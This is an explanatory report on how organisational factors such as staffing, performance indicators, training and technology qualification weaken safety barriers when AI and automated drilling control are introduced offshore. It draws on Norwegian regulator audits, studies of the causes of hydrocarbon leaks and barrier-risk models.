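# How organisational factors weaken safety barriers when AI is introduced into safety-critical operations

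## Safety barriers and the ways AI enters them

A safety barrier is a set of measures that detects a dangerous condition, stops it from becoming an accident, or limits the harm. Industries that can suffer major accidents, such as offshore oil and gas, chemicals and nuclear power, rely on barriers because good design has never been enough by itself. On the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, a leak of oil and gas grew into a fire that killed more than 160 people. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 killed 11 and caused the largest oil spill in US history. In such accidents barriers failed, fell short or were missing, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum from Norway's offshore regulator. (The regulator has since become the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil.)

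Companies are now introducing artificial intelligence (AI) into these operations. Jan Tore Ludvigsen, head of organisational safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, says in Havtil's *AI on human terms* that the company has more than 150 AI tools in its register. Many have little to do with accidents, such as those that translate text, help plan wells or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Others are more closely connected to safety barriers. Even when one of these models performs as its developers intended, the barrier can weaken, because it also depends on someone acting on the output, knowing that acting is their job, and having something to fall back on when the model is wrong or out of service.

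### A gas leak, element by element

In one example, gas leaks from a pipe joint on an offshore platform, and a detector triggers an alarm in the control room. Because detectors also give false alarms and stopping production costs money, the company has added an AI model that reads the sensor data and advises the control-room operator whether the alarm is real. The operator decides whether to shut down.

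The platform is imaginary, and it differs in one way from the regulator's own illustration. In the regulator's version, gas detection automatically cuts off ignition sources and stops production, and the operator then releases the pressure by hand. But a shutdown can also depend on a person. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the operator who manually shuts down production as one of its examples.

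The barrier function is the barrier's purpose, here to prevent a leak from causing an explosion. The Petroleum Safety Authority divides such a function into smaller ones: detecting the leak, isolating the leaking section and reducing the pressure in it. Each needs barrier elements, which the regulator groups into three kinds. Technical elements are equipment, such as the detectors, the logic that processes their signals, the push button and the valves. Operational elements are the safety-critical tasks people perform, here judging the alarm and starting the shutdown. Organisational elements are the people themselves, with defined roles and specific competence, such as the control-room operator. The memorandum summarises this in one question: "Who does what with which equipment in failure, hazard and accident situations?"

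The regulator's definition of a barrier element excludes many useful things, such as written procedures and the safety analysis a crew does before a job. This is because companies must set verifiable performance requirements for every element, and they will struggle to do that if anything that helps counts as a barrier.

Not everyone uses all three kinds of element. SINTEF reports that Statoil (now Equinor) defined operational elements as safety-critical tasks and did not explicitly define organisational elements. An earlier industry report had found it impractical to separate the task from the person who does it. The difference is partly one of terminology, but it also affects how requirements for operators are set. If the operator is an element, someone has to specify the competence and availability that operator needs, whereas if only the task is an element, those needs have to be included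 in the requirements for the task, where a hurried analysis could miss them. The regulator had reason to worry about such omissions, and rewrote its memorandum in 2017 after audits showed that companies concentrated on equipment and identified the human contribution only to a limited extent.

Barrier integrity is how far people can rely on a barrier to work when they need it. A faulty detector or an operator away from the desk lowers it. A performance-influencing factor is a condition that affects how likely a barrier element is to work but is not itself part of the barrier. For personnel, the regulator's examples include workload, the design of screens and controls, the assignment of responsibilities and organisational complexity.

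Several of those are choices that an organisation makes, called organisational factors. An example is a staffing plan that gives the operator three jobs at once. Organisational factors are easy to confuse with organisational elements, such as the operator.

### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw barriers on a diagram shaped like a bow tie. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of a hazard. On the platform, the hazard is gas under pressure and the top event is the leak. Lines run from threats on the left, such as corrosion or a badly fitted joint, through the knot to consequences on the right, such as a fire or an explosion. Barriers sit across these lines, on the left to prevent the top event and on the right to limit its consequences. The shutdown belongs on the right because it acts after the gas has started to leak.

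According to training slides from CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, each barrier in such a diagram must be able, on its own, to stop a threat or reduce a consequence. An active barrier must include the means to detect, decide and act. On the platform, the gas detector detects, the AI model and the operator share the decision, and the valves act. By this test, the model is only part of a barrier, and without the operator's decision nothing connects the detector to the valves. The diagram also shows "degradation factors", conditions that weaken a barrier, on separate branches attached to that barrier, and organisational factors would go there.

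*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report that the assurance company DNV wrote for Havtil, contains a second bow-tie diagram in which AI is the source of the trouble. At the centre is an unsafe operating condition caused by an AI system delivering bad data or a bad command. The threats on the left include poor data, ageing models, and errors in how people and AI work together. Limiting the AI to advice is a preventive barrier. The barriers on the right are manual override, independent shutdown systems, and rules that keep people out of the danger zone.

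Failures can be hard to notice because a model that meets a situation its training did not cover may raise no alarm. The barriers on the right may then not be activated until a person spots the problem. Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's AI research, argues more broadly in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing") that making the models safer matters but is not enough, and that the surrounding system has to catch their errors and limit the consequences.

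The two bow ties are compatible because the same AI adviser in a control room helps the operator judge a leak and can also lead the operator into error.

### Three roles for AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three safety specialists at Equinor, is the most direct attempt to connect AI with barrier thinking. It argues that the usual assessments of AI overlook the particular plant where the AI will work. Some test a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions, while others use lists of requirements too long for anyone to comply with in practice. The paper proposes using the industry's existing methods to assess how the AI affects that plant's barriers.

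The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it shows where to look for problems but not how often they occur or which kind is worst.

Ringstad and colleagues identify three possible roles for AI. First, it can be a technical barrier element, as when an application shuts down equipment while an accident is developing. Second, it can influence technical elements, for example by collecting data from across a facility and monitoring it for signs that the safety equipment is deteriorating. *Architecture for Dynamic Process Safety Management Using Digital Twin and Machine Learning* (Aljahwari and Prabhu, 2026) proposes such a system for oil and gas, which combines sensor data with a statistical model to track the state of barriers in real time. Third, AI can influence safety-critical tasks by supporting the people who perform them.

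The gas-leak adviser has the last of these roles because it changes how the operator judges the alarm. A small redesign would change its role. If the model could trigger the shutdown itself, it would be a technical element, and if it checked the detectors for faults, it would be influencing technical elements.

For now, there are good reasons to expect AI in the supporting roles. Safety functions in the petroleum industry use fairly simple logic, and the standards for their software are very strict, so Markussen and colleagues did not expect AI there in the near future. They thought it might one day be added to functions that only a human can activate today. Bye (2026) observes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital electronics in emergency shutdown systems, and that these systems do not seem ready for AI. A language model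 that is right 94 percent of the time may do well elsewhere, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

A safety barrier that depends on a person has the same limits when AI advises that person. Markussen and colleagues note that safety standards recommend crediting a barrier that needs human activation with reducing risk by no more than a factor of ten. Suppose a leak on the imaginary platform would lead to an explosion once in 1,000 years without the operator's shutdown. With the shutdown, the company could claim once in 10,000 years at best. Adding an AI adviser doesn't change this limit, because the operator still has to press the button.

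*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) shows how closely an AI model and its operators depend on each other, using the example of a ship taking on liquid hydrogen as fuel. The model predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and warns the control room, so that operators can act before the automatic emergency shutdown does. The analysis branches on whether the model predicts the danger, whether the operators then respond successfully, and, if either step fails, whether the automatic shutdown works.

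Call the chances of success at the three steps *b*, *c* and *d*. An accident then needs a failure somewhere in the first two steps and a failure of the shutdown as well:

probability of an accident, once hydrogen has escaped = (1 − *bc*)(1 − *d*)

The first bracket depends on the product *bc*. To use made-up figures, if the model catches 95 percent of dangerous releases and the operators respond properly to half of its warnings, the first two steps together fail 52.5 percent of the time. A better model that catches 99 percent reduces this only to 50.5 percent. With the original model, raising the operators' proper response rate to 90 percent reduces it to 14.5 percent.

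Flehmig and colleagues argue that adding components to monitor the AI and check its input data should raise *b*, but also complicates the operators' task. If nobody explains these components or trains people to use them, *c* may fall and the total risk may even rise. They propose multiplying the usual estimate of risk by a number between 0 and 2 that expresses how well technology, people and organisation fit together. Nobody has validated a way of measuring that number, and their case study is as conceptual as the Equinor paper, but the branching argument doesn't depend on the number.

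The platform in the running example is worse off in one respect. Its shutdown does not start until the operator acts, so it has no automatic step to serve as the second bracket.

Ringstad and colleagues argue that AI can also raise a barrier's integrity. Their example is the alarm flood, when a disturbance sets off so many alarms that operators struggle to see what is happening. An application that diagnoses the state of the plant could help operators do the safety-critical task better than they would alone. Bye notes that alarm floods have troubled process industries for decades, and that operators often read alarms as patterns to get an overview, a task that might suit AI. He leaves open whether operators would trust such a system when it was right, or keep trusting it when it failed.

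Ludvigsen told Havtil that Equinor tested an AI control-room assistant with real operators in a simulator, found its decisions too unreliable, and dropped the project. He still expects AI to improve safety by making the monitoring of safety systems better and keeping people away from hazardous work.

### Where the framework looks for trouble

Ringstad and colleagues sort the pitfalls of AI in a barrier system into technical, interaction and organisational factors. The technical factors concern the model, which may predict wrongly or drift as conditions move away from its training data. It may also have too little accident data to learn from, since a plant mostly produces data on normal operation. This last problem is serious for the gas-leak adviser, because it will have the least data on large real leaks.

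Interaction factors arise between the model and its user. Operators may rely on the advice too much, or distrust it and ignore it. They may also lose the ability to step in because the system has taken over the core of the task. The Equinor paper criticises current approaches for relying too heavily on human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it. Many of these approaches treat the human as the last barrier and assume that meaningful control is possible.

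The organisational factors get one dense paragraph in the paper, and it ranges widely. In the platform's control room they might look like this:

| Organisational factor | A possible form in the gas-leak example |
|---|---|
| Work design | The operator must check the model's advice while handling every other alarm on the screen. |
| Role definition | The operator thinks the model settles which alarms are false. The platform manager thinks the operator does. |
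| Redundancy | Nobody has decided how to judge alarms when the model is out of service. |
| Training and loss of skill | New operators learn to read the advice and get little practice with the raw detector signals. |
| Accountability | After a missed leak, the operator, the software team and the supplier can each point to one another. |
| Resources for upkeep | The budget paid for installation, with nothing for retraining the model when the process changes. |
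| Mismatch with the organisation's goals | The developers tuned the model to avoid needless shutdowns. The company wanted it to catch leaks sooner. |

The groups overlap. Ringstad and colleagues point out that failing to plan resources for maintaining a model makes the technical problems more likely. If the adviser misses a leak because nobody paid to retrain it, an investigator who examines only the software will record a prediction error but not the budget decision behind it. Over-reliance also depends partly on training and workload, even though it looks like a problem involving only the operator and the screen.

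The framework doesn't provide evidence on how much these factors matter, and the offshore industry has little evidence on AI specifically. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* states that the regulator had received no reports of AI incidents as of 2025, the year it wrote to companies about how its rules apply to AI. This offers little reassurance because nobody had yet drawn up criteria for reporting such incidents. The industry has a longer record with the software that runs parts of the drilling process, which Norwegian inspectors have audited rig by rig.

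## What inspectors found when drilling was automated on Norwegian rigs

To drill an offshore well, a crew rotates a long string of steel pipe with a bit at the end and pumps heavy fluid down through it. The fluid's pressure keeps the oil and gas in the rock. If the pressure is too low, oil and gas flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. A kick that nobody stops can become a blowout like the one on Deepwater Horizon. The driller runs the operation from a cabin full of screens and is among the first who can notice a kick and close the well. That makes the driller part of a safety barrier, like the control-room operator on the imaginary platform.

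Automated drilling control is software that runs or advises on parts of the drilling process while the driller monitors and intervenes. According to the Petroleum Safety Authority's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), it can combine well measurements with automatic calculations and a "digital twin", a computer model of the well that uses incoming data. The twin helps the crew make decisions and can also control the drilling equipment. The regulator accepts that such systems can reduce risk because they carry out operations more consistently and analyse more information than a crew could.

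Much of this is conventional automation, which relies more on programmed sequences and calculations about the physics of the well than on models that learn from data. Neither of the regulator's two rig audits described below uses the term artificial intelligence, but the regulator counts automated drilling among the industry's uses of AI. *Risk management and uncertainty of artificial intelligence in high hazard industry*, by three of the regulator's specialists (Lootz, Bergh and Heide, 2025), uses automated drilling as its example of an AI system that starts to take direct control under human supervision.

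The audits therefore provide little evidence of how crews cope with a model that drifts or that nobody can explain. They are more useful for understanding a situation common to both kinds of software, in which a person watches software do work that people used to do and has to step in when it fails.

### Transocean Enabler, 2021

In October 2021 three inspectors visited Transocean Enabler, a rig drilling for Equinor on the Johan Castberg field. They held 13 interviews, talked with operators at their workplaces and reviewed the companies' documents. The Petroleum Safety Authority's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) lists six nonconformities, the regulator's term for established breaches of the regulations.

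Rig personnel had helped shape the screens in several early workshops, which the inspectors praised. Most of the problems the inspectors found were in how the companies had organised the work around the software.

Equinor required the automation in its contract, and measured Transocean partly on speed and on how efficiently the crew used the automation. The inspectors saw 28 small performance indicators that timed individual operations, and parts of operations, in minutes and seconds. The figures were reviewed in daily meetings on the rig. The crew and their supervisors said the indicators created too much time pressure and that this affected safe working. The crew also ran operations in parallel to stay ahead of schedule, to an extent that could make people less vigilant about the operation in progress.

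People stayed in the operator's chair for three to six hours at a time, and sometimes for the whole shift. Interviewees said long sessions were mentally straining and could affect their vigilance. Transocean had no guidance on maximum session length, so the operator and supervisor decided when relief was needed, and a replacement had to be available. Transocean's pool of replacements was often short of people, and the rig then hired agency workers without requiring them to know the automation. When they didn't know it, the permanent staff had to take on the demanding jobs and had fewer colleagues who could relieve them in the chair.

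Before the automation arrived, a designated person kept the tally, the record of the drillstring's length, by hand in a spreadsheet. Afterwards, the rig used both the spreadsheet and a digital record called eTally, and interviewees disagreed about who was responsible for eTally. The rig's written procedure for the automation left out both eTally and the function for detecting kicks early, which is the part of the package closest to a safety barrier.

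Transocean expected the crew to drill in automated mode by default. Some interviewees said the threshold for taking manual control was high, which is worrying because the driller is meant to take over when needed. Switching modes can itself be hazardous, for instance if the driller takes over without knowing what the software was about to do. The company's procedures and risk analyses mostly did not address such risks, and most people on board were unaware of them.

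The software had about 300 updates, large and small, between its installation and the audit. The risk assessments mostly considered whether the update itself might go wrong. For some updates, neither the documents nor the interviews made clear how anyone had handled the risk to the drilling operation, individually or together. The regulator classed this as an "improvement point", meaning it suspected a breach but lacked the information to establish one, so it is weaker evidence than the six nonconformities.

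Equinor said at the start of the audit that a supplier developed the technology and tested its internal risks with a classification society, a body that certifies ships and rigs. Transocean was to assess the operational risks through management of change, its procedure for assessing and approving changes before making them. But Transocean could not produce an analysis of the operational risks of introducing the systems on this particular rig. The reports it had from hazard reviews in 2017 and 2021 were general and included little about people or organisation. Equinor, which had demanded the technology, had never checked whether Transocean's process worked and had no plan to do so.

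Equinor replied that it had taken measures to follow up the findings with every rig owner it had under contract. It was still introducing those measures five months later, when inspectors audited another of its rigs. The inspectors therefore left the subject out, so the second audit does not show whether the measures worked.

### Askepott, 2022

The second rig was Askepott, which the drilling contractor KCA Deutag ran for Equinor on the Oseberg field. It used Novos, a system from the supplier NOV that combines several drilling technologies and gives the driller one set of screens for them. After 14 interviews, and some supplementary ones with Equinor staff, the inspectors recorded six nonconformities for KCA Deutag and one for Equinor. The regulator has continued to focus on the issue behind Equinor's nonconformity since then.

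It concerned technology qualification, which means testing a new technology against criteria set beforehand and documenting that it meets the requirements in its real conditions of use. Equinor at first treated Novos as an upgrade and began to qualify it only two months after signing the purchase contract. By then, Equinor was requiring Novos in its contracts with rig owners. These included Odfjell and Transocean in 2018, Valaris in 2019 and Maersk in 2020.

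The qualification plan assumed that a successful first use would come before wider use. For that first use, Equinor relied on the existence of installation procedures and user manuals, and on a June 2019 factory test of the system intended for the Johan Sverdrup field. A factory test shows whether hardware and software work as built, but nobody had installed or used the system on Johan Sverdrup before Equinor went on to other facilities. The plan also called for an evaluation after the first three mobile rigs, but none took place. The inspectors concluded that at least eight facilities had adopted Novos before Equinor had made sure that it could meet the regulations.

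Equinor tested the technology, but mostly to check whether the system worked and connected properly with other equipment. The company said that users had taken part, but it could not point to any criteria for operational or human factors. A system can pass such tests even if the driller cannot follow what it is doing.

On Askepott, Novos did not share an interface with Cyberbase, the drilling control system already on the rig. The two showed the same information in different ways, and the operator had to enter related settings in both. Novos sometimes stopped or did something unexpected, for reasons the crew found hard to work out. Novos was meant to give drillers a better understanding of the situation, but some drillers said they had lost their "feel" for the well now that they were monitoring more and drilling less.

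A more basic fault with the alarms was that applications from other suppliers could run inside Novos but had no access to its alarm system. If one of them detected a fault or deviation that mattered for safety, the driller learned of it only if someone at an operations centre on land telephoned the rig. In the bow-tie diagram, that call was the only link between detecting the problem and deciding what to do, and it depended on someone ashore noticing the problem and reaching a driller who had time to listen. KCA Deutag's risk reviews had not examined what would happen if data from the well dropped out, or how people on the rig and ashore should work together on advice based on that data.

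The alarms that did reach the cabin were too numerous. Many had been active in Novos for a long time, and no one had acknowledged them. KCA Deutag analysed the alarm load once a year from one week's sample, without specifying whether the rig should be drilling that week. Even so, the number of standing alarms exceeded the company's own limit.

Crew members on Askepott often switched to manual, either because they doubted the system or because the automation was too slow to meet the rig's performance indicators, which measured operations to two decimal places. People on board had limited awareness of the risks of switching. On Enabler, some of the crew had found it hard to leave automated mode. Neither company had worked out when a driller should take over, or what could go wrong when they did.

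#### Closing the action without doing the work

KCA Deutag had known about several of these problems for years. A 2019 risk review of Novos had found that the drillers' workload could lead to human error, and it produced a list of actions. KCA Deutag cancelled the human factors analysis, a study of whether the tasks and screens suit the people who use them, and the action on changing from automated to manual mode. It closed the action on increased workload by citing an analysis of the screens that it had scheduled for late 2022, after the inspectors' visit, and the reuse of a configuration form.

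The faults in the interface had a similar history. DNV had pointed them out when it checked the design in 2019. KCA Deutag registered a nonconformity but closed it soon afterwards, because the supplier had done its own analysis and promised to fix the faults in future updates. KCA Deutag did not know what the analysis contained and could not get access to it. The updates that followed mostly made small changes to the graphics.

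These are some of the strongest findings in the two audits because they rest on the company's own records, not on memories or feelings reported in interviews. The records contain the warning, the planned response and the cancellation. They also indicate that somebody had identified the risk on the human side of the technology. The organisation then had no procedure that kept the action open until someone had done the work and checked its effect.

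The written instructions gave the driller little guidance on monitoring. They were mostly checklists for setting up Novos and did not describe what the operator should do once it was running. Crew members took courses before the technology was finished, and the course material did not match what they later found on the rig. Many relied on remote support from trainers. Managers told the inspectors at the start that people on board would know the risk assessments and the resulting actions, but in the interviews, supervisors and crew knew little about either.

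### The orders to Equinor and Vår Energi

In June 2022 the regulator ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos. The two met three times in 2023, and the regulator asked Equinor several times to clarify its criteria and explain how they represented real use. The regulator, by then called Havtil, later learned through other work that Novos was in use or about to be used on several more mobile rigs.

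Havtil called Equinor in on 12 September 2025 and asked how far the qualification of Novos had come. Equinor had chosen to keep it at technology readiness level 4, "ready for first use", on a scale of how close a technology is to proven use, according to Havtil's notice of a new order (Havtil, 2025). More than three years after the first order, the qualification had not advanced since the audit, while the number of rigs with Novos had grown.

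Havtil called this a serious breach of the regulations. Its order of 19 December 2025 required Equinor to demonstrate, through qualification, that the use of Novos can meet the requirements before any further facility starts using it. The deadline was 1 June 2026. The order applied only to further facilities, so rigs that already had Novos did not have to switch it off. Havtil gave Equinor three weeks to appeal and required that the employees' representatives, including the safety delegates, be told of the decision. Havtil's notice does not record whether Equinor met the deadline.

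The same question came up at a second oil company while that order was being prepared. From 10 to 12 December 2025, Havtil audited Vår Energi, which was introducing automated drilling on rigs it hires. The audit was narrower than the earlier two. It included only three interviews, all with managers, so it is good evidence of how the company made its decisions but not of what happened in the driller's cabin.

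Vår Energi had no process for technology qualification. It had recognised during 2025 that it needed one, but had not started the work. It had decided that qualification was unnecessary for Novos and a related system, Drilltronics, because the industry had used them since 2017. According to Havtil's audit report, the company based this decision on the suppliers' own assessments and on good experience elsewhere in the industry.

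That reasoning is common and often sensible, but it works only if somebody has evaluated the earlier use. Vår Energi was treating Novos as proven, although three months earlier Equinor, one of the system's main users, had told Havtil that it still rated Novos as ready for first use. Equinor had also skipped the evaluation that was supposed to follow the first three rigs. Each new customer could make Novos look better established to the next one without adding any evidence about how crews coped with it.

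Vår Energi agreed that three other technologies needed qualification, but it had no process for this and used its management of change procedure instead. Havtil found that procedure unsuitable because it did not provide for setting qualification criteria, either for a single technology or for several that had to work together. The company's acceptance criteria were general aims. It said it followed DNV's standard for qualifying technology, but it could not produce the specific criteria the standard describes. Its risk assessments also did not clearly show the risk of a major accident.

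Havtil (2026) described the breaches as serious individually and together, and issued an order on 5 February 2026. The order required Vår Energi to prepare criteria that represented the real conditions of use and to show that the technologies met the requirements before putting the systems into use. The company had two weeks to present a binding plan. Havtil's notice does not include the company's response.

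Equinor had a qualification process but went ahead with the automation without completing it. Vår Energi had no such process, even though Havtil had met with the company in 2024 about the difficulties of qualifying and using these systems. Both companies decided to use the automation before anyone had shown that a crew could supervise it safely.

### The wider industry

Two rigs and one set of managers are a narrow base for conclusions, but Lootz and colleagues draw on wider evidence: the regulator's audits since 2018, meetings with suppliers and users of digital technology over the same period, and studies the regulator commissioned. They report what they have repeatedly seen and heard without counting how many companies or projects it applies to, so words such as "many" and "frequently" in their paper are not based on a count.

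Their most common theme is faith in the human in the loop. Many experts and leaders told them that a system would be safe because a person would always be there to detect problems and intervene. Few seemed to know the research on how well people monitor automation. The two rig audits show a practical obstacle to such intervention. Askepott's crew were supposed to monitor Novos and step in, but the system often didn't present information in a way that let them do so effectively.

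A related answer was that user representatives had taken part in development. Lootz and colleagues found that these users sometimes joined late, or concentrated on normal operations rather than on how the system would perform as a barrier in an emergency. The Enabler case suggests that involving users early isn't enough. Its users attended workshops years before the audit and helped design the screens, but workshops about screens don't settle how long someone should sit in the chair or who is responsible for the tally.

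Companies often left safety delegates, the workers' elected representatives on safety, out of digital projects, even those that brought major changes to the organisation. The delegates might have objected to the 28 stopwatch indicators. Human factors specialists also had a limited role. Risk assessments tended to examine one system and one user at a time, although a driller's cabin contains several people and many systems. Such assessments would miss problems like the two sets of alarms and settings on Askepott.

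Suppliers did not always tell buyers what digital solution they were getting, or tell them about later changes or updates. A buyer that doesn't know about an update can't assess its risk. It was also sometimes unclear whether the supplier or the buyer would maintain the system.

Lootz and colleagues have also met AI developers who had a strong knowledge of major accidents and risk management and were keen to qualify their systems before use. Some developers firmly opposed plans to use language models to retrieve company information in high-risk settings, because a model might invent an answer or alter a safety-critical detail. Others thought highly of the same tools. This variation suggests that the weaknesses come from how companies staff and run their projects and are not an unavoidable result of the technology.

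According to the paper, the regulator had received no reports of AI incidents. Its specialists had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies and knew of no investigation of an AI incident anywhere in the petroleum industry. For gas leaks and well-control incidents, by contrast, the Norwegian industry has spent decades reporting near misses, studying their causes and changing its practices. Faults in automated drilling do get recorded, and the documents that the inspectors collected on Askepott include an entry about a lost signal from the drillpipe. But without criteria for what counts as an AI incident, such an entry is likely to remain a record of a technical fault that nobody compares with similar cases on other rigs.

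### What audits can prove

An audit can establish that a company broke a rule or that a condition for safe work was missing, as with the cancelled analysis on Askepott and the missing guidance on time in the chair. Neither rig report attributes a kick, an injury or a near miss to the weaknesses it describes. The inspectors also didn't measure how much safer the automation might have made other parts of the work, so the audits can't show whether the rigs were more dangerous with it than without it.

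The inspectors' findings also lack a comparison with rigs that had no automation, and some of the same complaints arise where automation is not the issue. *Bekymringsmelding vedr IO* ("Letter of concern about integrated operations"), written in 2024 by the Norwegian energy workers' union SAFE, is about Equinor's model for dividing work between offshore crews and centres on land. It summarises a consultant's report that drilling personnel felt pressure from schedules and performance indicators, received safety-critical tasks they did not think they were competent to do, and had trouble communicating with the centres on land. The union has an interest in the matter, but its account fits what the inspectors heard. Some of the pressure on Enabler and Askepott may well have been there before the software. If so, automation added a monitoring task to jobs that were already overloaded, which calls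 for a different remedy than if automation had caused the overload.

The regulator chooses its audits according to risk, and both rigs were drilling for Equinor, so nobody can calculate from them how common these weaknesses are. The sources also agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. One inspector led both rig audits, and Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, who took part in both, co-wrote the 2025 paper with two others.

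Still, Enabler and Askepott had different owners and largely different software, and the inspectors found several of the same conditions on both: no guidance on time in the driller's chair, performance indicators that rewarded speed, little practical training for people who joined after the installation, and crews who did not know the risks of changing modes. The findings are therefore hard to attribute to a single contractor's practices or a single supplier's product. The audits cannot show how often such conditions cause a driller to miss a kick, and the industry has not been collecting the incident data that could.

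## How an organisational weakness becomes a barrier failure

The rig inspectors documented poor working conditions but no accident that resulted from them. Judging how much such conditions matter requires tracing each step from a decision in an office to a barrier failure offshore.

On the imaginary gas platform, the path could begin with staffing. Managers expect the AI adviser to reduce the time operators spend on false alarms, so they remove the second control-room operator from the night shift. This changes a working condition, because the remaining operator must now handle every alarm, answer the radio and check the adviser's recommendations alone. One night, gas leaks from a pipe joint. The adviser rates the resulting alarm as probably false, and the operator, who is dealing with a stopped pump, takes six minutes to look at the raw detector signals. The shutdown comes too late to prevent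 the gas from igniting.

None of these links is certain. Leaks are rare, the adviser would usually be right, and even an overloaded operator would catch some of its mistakes. The managers could run the night shift this way for years without an explosion and take that as evidence that one operator was enough.

Tasks also fail in different ways. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011), a technical description of a Norwegian risk model, separates leaving a task out from doing it badly. People who do a task badly may have misjudged the situation, slipped while carrying out a sound plan, or knowingly broken a rule. The operator on the platform might never look at the raw signals, look at them but wrongly blame a faulty sensor, isolate the wrong section of pipe, or take a shortcut that the procedure forbids. Training could help an operator who misreads the signals, but it would do little about a shortcut that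 supervisors tolerate.

### Hidden and immediate failures

If a mechanic opens the wrong valve on a pressurised pipe, gas escapes at once. If the mechanic tightens the bolts on a joint unevenly while the pipe is empty, nothing happens until someone restores the pressure, perhaps days later. *Operational Risk Analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007), a report on modelling the causes of offshore leaks, separates these errors because different barriers apply to them. A hidden error leaves time for an inspection or a second person's check to find it, but after an immediate release the crew can only limit the consequences.

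Weaknesses stay hidden longest in barriers that are rarely activated, such as the gas shutdown. If the developers tuned the adviser to avoid needless shutdowns, it would look like an improvement on every day without a leak, because operators would see fewer false alarms and production would continue. Its response to a real leak might not be tested until one occurred. An adviser that freezes is less dangerous in this respect, because the operator can see that it has stopped and go back to the raw signals.

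Askepott had weaknesses of both kinds. Crew members knew from watching Novos that it sometimes stopped unexpectedly, but they had no similar way of discovering that KCA Deutag's risk reviews had never examined a loss of data from the well.

### Evidence from Norwegian gas leaks

In 2008 bad weather interrupted a maintenance job on a Norwegian offshore installation, and the crew left. When work resumed the next day, some key people were missing. Nobody did the independent check of the finished work, possibly because of the interruption, and a joint with unevenly tightened bolts leaked.

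This was one of 56 leaks that Vinnem and Røed (2012) studied for the Norwegian oil industry's association in *Analysis of causes of hydrocarbon leaks in 2008–2011*. They included leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms per second from process equipment, and classified each one themselves from the companies' investigation reports. People working on the equipment contributed to 36 of the 56 leaks, or 64 percent. In 13 cases someone had fitted a joint or its bolts incorrectly during maintenance, and in eight someone had left a valve in the wrong position afterwards.

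Before a crew opens a pipe, it normally prepares a plan showing which valves to close, and as a safeguard someone verifies that the valves match the plan. Someone also verifies the valves when the crew puts the equipment back into service. Vinnem and Røed counted 15 cases in which nobody did the verification and seven in which someone did it but missed the error. Some of the failed checks took place in an office, away from the equipment.

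The skipped checks were often "silent deviations", the investigators' term for practices that broke company requirements but that an installation had come to accept. Investigation reports often contained the explanation "it is not our practice to carry out verifications". The missing check was therefore an organisational weakness as well as an individual lapse. A new mechanic on such an installation would learn to skip it by copying everyone else.

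The companies had recorded underlying causes for 47 of the leaks, on average 3.4 per leak. They cited poor work practice in 29 cases, failure to follow governing documents such as procedures in 20, and poor risk assessment or awareness in 20. Some reports traced the problem back to management. Warnings about vibration and noise had gone unanswered, a work order had been outstanding for several years, and one installation had too few staff.

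These findings support the causal path, but they don't show how strong each link is. The study included only jobs that ended in a leak, so the checks must have failed or been absent. To calculate how much a skipped check raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how often crews skipped it and nothing leaked. Vinnem and Røed could not confirm that every missing check had been mandatory.

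The investigations varied in quality, and staff on the installation carried out most of them. Gilroy, Dumolo and Porter write in *Identifying the Causes of Hydrocarbon Releases on Offshore Platforms* that organisations typically concentrate on the equipment and omit the reasons for human error and the organisational factors that contributed. The leak figures may therefore understate management's part. Vinnem and Røed found that time pressure, competence and supervision came up less often than one might expect. These factors may matter less than the rig audits suggest, or investigators may seldom have asked about them.

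Later figures are similar. *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations* (2015) covers 78 leaks from 2008 to 2014, about 60 percent of which occurred during work on the equipment. Its sample overlaps with the earlier one, so it is only partly new evidence. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Cause Analysis Hydrocarbon Leaks 2012–2017* (2019) attributes about 40 percent of leaks at least partly to design. A leak can belong in both groups, for example when a poorly designed joint is easy to assemble wrongly. The association's presentation repeats earlier advice from SINTEF that companies should remove poor technical solutions instead of working around them. With an AI adviser, that would mean redesigning a confusing screen before adding another instruction to use it carefully.

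These studies concern leaks from process equipment and do not examine AI, so their percentages are not direct evidence about it. They still offer a useful warning. Discussions of human oversight often concern how well a person can spot a model's errors, but the leak cases involved more skipped checks (15) than failed ones (seven), which suggests that the person may not check at all.

### Putting numbers on the path

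Offshore risk analyses have traditionally focused on technical systems and largely left out human and organisational factors, as Zhen, Vinnem and colleagues observe in *Quantitative risk modelling of maintenance work on major offshore process equipment*. The Norwegian research project BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis) started in 2003 to fill this gap for oil and gas leaks. Aven, Sklet and Vinnem (2006) described its method in *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (Bora-Release)*, and Haugen and colleagues then developed a general version.

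An analyst using BORA starts with the average probability of an error across the industry and adjusts it for conditions on a particular platform:

revised probability = average probability × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)

Each *w* is a weight for how much a factor matters, and the weights add up to 1. Each *s* is a score for the factor's condition on this platform, where 1 is the industry average and higher is worse.

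Experts set the weights in workshops, first individually and then by agreement. For the error of omitting an independent check that the company had specified, they gave work practice a weight of 0.45, supervision 0.27, communication 0.18 and time pressure 0.09. The leak study later found that work practice was the most frequently cited cause. That agreement is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Vinnem worked on both projects and the leak study built on BORA's methods.

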